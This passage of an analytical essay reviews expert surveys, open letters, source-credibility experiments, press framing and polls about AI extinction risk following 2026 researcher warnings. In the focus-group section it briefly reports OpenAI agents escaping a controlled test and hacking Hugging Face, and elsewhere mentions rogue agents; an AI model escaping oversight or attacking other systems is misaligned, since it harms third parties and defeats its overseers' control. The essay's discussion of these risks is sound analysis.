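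A person could sign the statement while putting the risk at 50%, 5% or 0.5%. Russell, whose limit for acceptable risk is 1 in 100 million per year, would have had reason to sign even if he had thought the danger very remote. The signatures are therefore almost no evidence of how large the signers thought the danger was. They do show that serious people thought it worth working on, which refuted the claim that nobody in AI took it seriously.

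An open letter also doesn't show what share of researchers agree with it. Three hundred scientists would be 1.5% of the 20,000 whom AI Impacts later contacted, but that isn't a fair measure of support for the statement, because nobody knows how many of the 20,000 had a chance to sign. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy, disliked the wording or never seen the letter.

"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of July 2026, has the same difficulty, although its signatories are closer to the subject. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed it, but the number who could have signed depends on which companies count and on whether lawyers and salespeople do. To use two invented totals, the signatories would be 13% of 10,000 eligible people or about 3% of 40,000. Signatories can usually see who signed before them, so a famous name early on may bring in many others, and the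 thousandth signature is much weaker independent evidence than the first. Still, publicly signing a letter about one's own industry carries some risk, which makes a signature better evidence of sincerity than an answer to an anonymous survey.

The 2024 survey shows that researchers are split over how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A letter supporting any of these positions could easily have gathered a thousand names, so the letter doesn't show that researchers in general want a slowdown.

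For the International AI Safety Report 2026, an official assessment, Yoshua Bengio chaired a group of more than 100 experts who summarised the research on general-purpose AI. Governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel that commented on the drafts. Climate scientists prepare their reports in a similar way, though the experts kept control of the AI report's text. Contributors had to give reasons and answer objections, unlike people who answer a survey or sign a petition.

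A large group can put its name to such a text partly because the text may describe a dispute without resolving it. The report records that experts disagree about the chance that people lose control of AI, and it doesn't offer a probability of extinction. Bengio is among the most worried scientists in the field, but he couldn't present his own estimate as the group's finding. The report is the best of these sources for learning which claims about AI systems have evidence behind them, though a reader who wants a number will find it evasive. The absence of a number suggests that the contributors had none they could all defend.

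### Whether such a wide spread is a consensus

Experts broadly agree that the danger from AI deserves research. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 72% wanted more work on safety, and only 17% of Field's respondents thought that safety work wastes time and often slows important progress. There is no consensus on the probability of extinction. The middle 90% of answers run from 0% to 70%, so most respondents would reject the median estimate.

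Surveying more researchers would make the estimate of their average opinion more precise, but it wouldn't bring their opinions closer together, as Grace and colleagues say of their own forecasts. Experts also disagree about AI when the question is much clearer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

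Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this disagreement is a bad sign, because experts in a mature technical field don't differ so widely about how a machine will behave. They write that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked global catastrophe. But the pioneers of modern AI are split, with Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other.

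Yudkowsky and Soares add that a field's immaturity is normally reassuring, because physicists who still argued about the nature of matter were in no position to build a bomb. AI is different, they say, because companies can "grow" powerful systems through training without understanding how they work inside. The two ask readers to imagine physicists who produce larger and larger explosions while still disputing the basic principles, and say that a lack of consensus should then worry people.

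The "100 out of 100" figure is a guess, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project is also unfair to AI researchers. The project's scientists supposedly agreed on how bad a nuclear war would be if it happened. Nearly all AI researchers would presumably agree that losing control of a hostile superintelligence would be catastrophic. They disagree about whether it will happen, and physicists in 1945 would have disagreed just as much about the chance of a nuclear war.

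Sceptics draw the opposite lesson from the same disagreement. They argue that a field too immature to predict how its systems will behave can't predict that they will kill everyone. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* compares the extinction forecast with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can check that Musk's company has no working vehicle or lander, but the extinction forecast offers few such details to check. On this view, experts' failure to agree on rejecting an untestable claim does not make it more credible.

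Both readings infer too much from the disagreement. In a field without a tested theory, experts would probably disagree about the risk of extinction if it were 0.1% and also if it were 30%, so their disagreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change a reader's estimate. The disagreement is much better evidence against certainty. An expert who puts the risk at 99%, or at zero, has to explain how he knows what most of his colleagues don't. Yudkowsky and Soares make a more defensible claim when they say only that a lack of consensus is "not evidence that things are fine", and they tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

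Their example of the growing explosions is about who should bear the burden of proof. They think that engineers who don't understand a powerful device should stop until they do, while a sceptic would ask for proof of danger before anyone gives up the benefits. Both sides could accept every number in the surveys and still disagree about this.

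## How titles affect what the public believes

Most people will never read a survey of AI researchers, and in September 2026 they saw the extinction forecast in headlines that gave the speaker's job and sometimes a number. Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how much a speaker's standing changes what listeners believe, usually by attributing the same message to different speakers.

### Trusted and distrusted sources

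Hovland and Weiss asked students for their opinions on four topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, in a classic experiment reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). The students later read an article on each question. Each article's wording stayed the same, but its stated source varied. Some students were told that the submarine article came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party.

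Straight after reading, students had moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23% of cases when the source was trusted and about 7% when it was distrusted, after Hovland and Weiss subtracted those who moved the other way. Students learned the facts equally well from both. Four weeks later the gap had closed, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss concluded that students had come to separate what they had read from who had written it, so their early scepticism faded. When Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded participants of the source in a follow-up two years later, the difference returned.

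The students' first reaction was reasonable, since Oppenheimer was more likely than *Pravda* to be right about submarines. The later change is harder to defend, because *Pravda* had not become more reliable in a month. A reader who dismissed Hubinger's figure in September because an AI company pays him could find it more believable by October if she remembers the figure but forgets why she doubted it.

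Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) investigated when a source matters most in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 undergraduates a recorded proposal that students should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject before graduating. The recordings and instructions differed in three respects:

- The university might introduce the examination the next year, or only in ten years, when the listeners would have left.
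- The proposal came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
- The arguments were strong and used data, or were weak and relied on anecdote and opinion.

The students responded mainly to the quality of the arguments if the examination might affect them, and mainly to the source if it was ten years away. Macmillan's textbook graph of the results, *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, shows this reversal.

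Other experiments found the same pattern with sources who were famous or likable rather than expert. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine advertisement in which either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed a product. The endorser had more influence on students who had little interest in the product. Chaiken (1980) found that involved listeners changed their minds more after six arguments, whether or not they liked the speaker. Uninvolved listeners responded to a likable speaker but not to the arguments.

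Someone who sees Hubinger's extinction forecast in a news feed may well treat it as remote, even though extinction would affect every reader. The forecast runs to 2036, which is as far off as the exam was for the students who thought they would escape it. So the experiments don't necessarily predict that readers will look past his job and examine his case. His post also contains no argument, so even a reader who took the forecast personally would have none to judge.

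### A Nobel laureate's name on a paper

An author's name can affect how competent readers judge a paper, even when they have the whole argument in front of them. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. Every reviewer received the same paper, but some saw only the laureate's name on it, some only the associate's, and some no name.

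| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Little-known associate | 65% |

If reviewers had judged only the argument, the three percentages would have been about equal. Some of the difference may be sensible, because a reviewer can't repeat every calculation and the laureate had worked on the paper, so his name was evidence about the parts she couldn't check. But she would need to trust him a great deal for this to explain a gap of 42 percentage points. A newspaper reader can check far less of the case that AI could cause extinction than a finance researcher can check of a finance paper, so one might expect a title to influence her at least as much.

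### Telling people what most experts think

Experiments on scientific consensus test the effect of agreement among many scientists rather than the view of a single authority. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. In a typical experiment, only some participants read that a large majority of scientists agree on a fact, such as that humans are warming the climate.

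The messages changed people's idea of what scientists think much more than they changed people's own beliefs. The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations on perceived scientific agreement and 0.12 on belief in the fact itself. Compared with people who hadn't read a message, the median reader would rank at about the 71st percentile for perceived agreement but only about the 55th for belief. People can therefore learn that experts are worried without becoming much more worried themselves. Coxon's thread mostly reported what insiders believe, so his readers may have responded in the same way.

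Telling people that experts agree can have little effect if they also hear that many people with degrees disagree. Van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. Other participants saw the same message followed by a website claiming that 31,000 scientists had signed a petition denying human-caused warming, and their estimates hardly moved. The petition was misleading because almost none of the signers were climate scientists.

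Quoting one expert on each side can also make a consensus harder to recognize. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many economists on a panel agreed and disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Although they had seen the same counts as everyone else, they were worse at distinguishing statements on which the economists nearly all agreed from those that divided the panel.

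A television debate between Hinton and LeCun would accurately show viewers that AI researchers are divided on the probability of extinction, but it could also give them the false impression that researchers are equally divided on whether the danger deserves research.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test of arguments for fearing AI, including one from expert opinion. The organisers asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something close to it, showed each person one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. In the main round of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, even worse than a control "argument" that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

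This result could show that people listen to experts, even though it looks like evidence that they ignore them. The argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and participants' estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. One commenter pointed out that people may have moved towards the experts' number, which for most of them meant moving down. The test was also small, with about 45 people for each argument, and the organisers called it "scrappy".

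### Experiments with warnings about AI

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same warning of extinction from AI and varied whether it came from an academic, a lab employee, a chief executive or a former employee. Any claim about how much Hubinger's title influenced the public is therefore an extrapolation from research on other topics.

The closest experiment is about AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either nothing or a short favourable or critical text from a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100, and the group that read nothing averaged 8.5.

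| Text | Change if from a scientist | Change if from a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Critical | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that their message changed opinions substantially, but who delivered it made almost no difference. Of the many outcomes they measured, only the preference for an AI-enabled fridge depended on the messenger. They cite an earlier study of home heating in which four kinds of messenger also did equally well.

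However, the journalist in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on scientific authority. The experiment shows that readers didn't mind hearing about science second-hand, but not that they would believe anyone. The texts also contained facts about energy use that seemed to support their conclusions. A prediction of "more than 10%" with no supporting facts gives readers less to consider besides who made it.

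Field gave AI experts short texts by authors including Stuart Russell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The texts differed in their arguments as well as their authors, so the results can't isolate the effect of a name either.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) hints at how the public responds to warnings from chief executives. Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 to test messages in favour of AI safety rules. In July, it told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the three names with the story of OpenAI's agents, which had escaped a controlled test that summer and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.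 Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real to both groups.

It makes sense that an event persuaded people more than a list of names, because a listener can think about an event without first deciding whether to trust the person who reports it. But Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it made other changes to the script between rounds that could also have helped, such as admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction.

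*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event with a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. The newcomers may have deferred to the speakers, or they may have heard good arguments that were new to them but familiar to the experts. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no second audience that heard the same case from an unknown speaker.

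Researchers could easily run a proper experiment by showing people the same paragraph of warning and changing only the line that identifies the speaker. One version would give no name. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is a guess, each version would need about 1,100 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Five versions would take about 5,500 people. The researchers should also ask again after a month, since the Yale students' first reactions to a source did not last.

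### How the press described the speakers

A job title can affect readers only in the form they see, and news reports sometimes change it. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years "doing pretraining research". Italiano (2026) used the headline *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, although the article's summary used Coxon's phrase. In *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, Leong (2026) went further, calling Coxon "an AI safety researcher" and "a key researcher" who had spent the three years "leading pretraining efforts" at both companies. The article also reproduced Coxon's post, in which he claimed only to have done the research.

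Someone can do research for three years without leading anything, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months. Changing "pretraining" to "safety" is more misleading than overstating his seniority. It suggests that he studied the danger professionally, which makes him sound better qualified to forecast it. It also hides what was unusual about his warning. Readers expect a safety researcher to worry about safety, but Coxon's job was to make models more capable. Leong's headline also attributed to Coxon a deadline of 2036, which comes from Hubinger's estimate, not Coxon's thread.

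Other outlets were more careful. Reuters called Coxon simply "a researcher at Anthropic", and TheWrap's headline called him an "Ex-Anthropic Employee".

Hubinger's title needed less embellishment, but some reports dropped the word "personally" from his estimate. Leong wrote that Hubinger had "confirmed that internal teams believe AI could wipe out humanity, estimating the probability" at more than 10% within the decade. A reader could easily conclude that teams at Anthropic had worked out the figure. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, attributed the figure to Hubinger alone but did not mention that it was a personal estimate. By contrast, Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* said in a subheading that "his number is personal" and explained that Anthropic had announced no such probability.

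Attributing a researcher's figure to their employer makes one opinion look like many. When a company publishes a figure, readers can reasonably assume that several people examined the reasoning and that somebody approved it. They have no grounds to assume this about a researcher's reply on X.

Seniority does not explain why Coxon's thread reached so many people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the thread with earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic drew about 1 million. Coxon was more junior than either of them, and the thread passed 100 million views.

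Lichtenberg credits the timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in spring 2026, so Coxon's audience was already angry with the industry. The article also points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and repeat it more because they find it plausible. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore no evidence that Coxon was right, and it doesn't show how many viewers believed him.

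### What the polls can show

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in the weeks after the warnings. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote that a Politico poll showed most Americans were "buying" AI leaders' claim that the technology could destroy humanity. A poll can show that people share AI leaders' fear, but those people could have got it from the Hugging Face incident, films or their own experience of chatbots.

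The size of the fear also depends heavily on the question:

- *CBS News/YouGov, 16 to 18 September 2026.* Most of the 2,051 adults worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*
- *Quinnipiac, published 30 September.* In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.
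- *Reuters/Ipsos, October.* 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future.
- *ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October.* 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. The share was 40% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans.

These results don't conflict. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could be "somewhat concerned" about human survival, agree that AI "could" get out of control, and still not call the risk high. The last two results differ because the wording changed, so they aren't evidence that fear halved in October.

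To measure a change in opinion, a pollster has to put the same question to the same kind of sample before and after the event. Some pollsters did this:

| Question | Earlier result | September or October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
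| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | About the same in August 2025 | 62% |

Coxon and Hubinger evidently didn't start the trend towards more negative views of AI. The Quinnipiac poll recorded a rise of 11 percentage points in the year before the warnings and no further rise afterwards. The earlier Quinnipiac figures come from Birnbaum (2026), *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar trend in polling by Gallup and Bentley University, where the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

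The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, so opinion may have worsened slightly, but the rise could be chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as large, the margin of error for the change is about 4.2 points, which is more than the 3-point rise.

The third question in the table is the closest to the extinction forecast, and opinion on it hardly changed in 14 months. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), a copy of the Reuters report on the August 2025 survey, gives a sample of 4,446 adults and a margin of about 2 points, so the survey would probably have detected a large shift but might have missed a small one. The reader in the invented example, who defers to an alignment lead, raised her estimate of the danger from 2.8% to 4%, but she would probably give a pollster the same answer before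 and after. Steady results therefore don't show that the warnings had no influence.

Even a clear rise in September could not have shown the effect of a job title alone, because the same weeks brought further news of rogue agents, a call from Anthropic's chief executive for a slower pace, and bitter local disputes over data centres. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Comparing them with the other respondents would not isolate the effect either, because people who follow AI news probably already held different opinions.

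In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, participants who read about AI's use of electricity became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points on the 200-point scale. This suggests that one worry about AI can lead to another, so anger about a local data centre could make people more afraid of AI even if they never hear a researcher's warning.

The October poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) has the same limits. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Coxon shares this view, but people can reach it because they fear for their jobs.

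### Distrust of companies and belief in their warnings

Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in them, and 74% had little or none. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* describes a survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 about whether particular executives could be trusted to act responsibly on AI. Three quarters did not trust Amodei, who has warned about the dangers of AI more openly than most of his rivals, and about 70% did not trust Altman.

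Anthropic's survey in late 2025 found that 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 43% for independent experts. These figures don't show that the public would discount a warning from Anthropic's staff but believe the same warning from a professor, because trusting someone to make a decision differs from believing what he says. A person who would never let a tobacco company write health policy could still believe its chief scientist's warning that cigarettes kill.

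Distrust of AI companies could make an employee's warning more persuasive. CBS News (2026) found in May that large majorities thought AI companies encourage people to use AI so that the companies can gain power and replace workers. Someone who believes this expects the companies to play down the danger, so she may take a warning from an employee more seriously. Or she may see the warning as another attempt to gain power. The trust polls can't show which reaction is more common.

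The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. The trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and non-profit organisations, while one person in five trusted nobody. The word "researcher" may therefore make people more likely to trust a speaker, even if the name of an AI company doesn't.

But AI scientists came last on nearly every measure of trust in a study comparing scientists from several fields, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*. The study surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. Worry about unintended consequences was a major reason for the low trust, so some people may distrust AI scientists because they already share Hubinger's fear of what those scientists are building.

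In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* asked about "the leaders of major AI companies". The question covers general trustworthiness, not just decisions, so it comes closer to measuring whether people would believe a warning. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks don't run a company. To learn how the public regards people like them, a pollster would have to ask separately about researchers at AI companies and researchers who have resigned from one.
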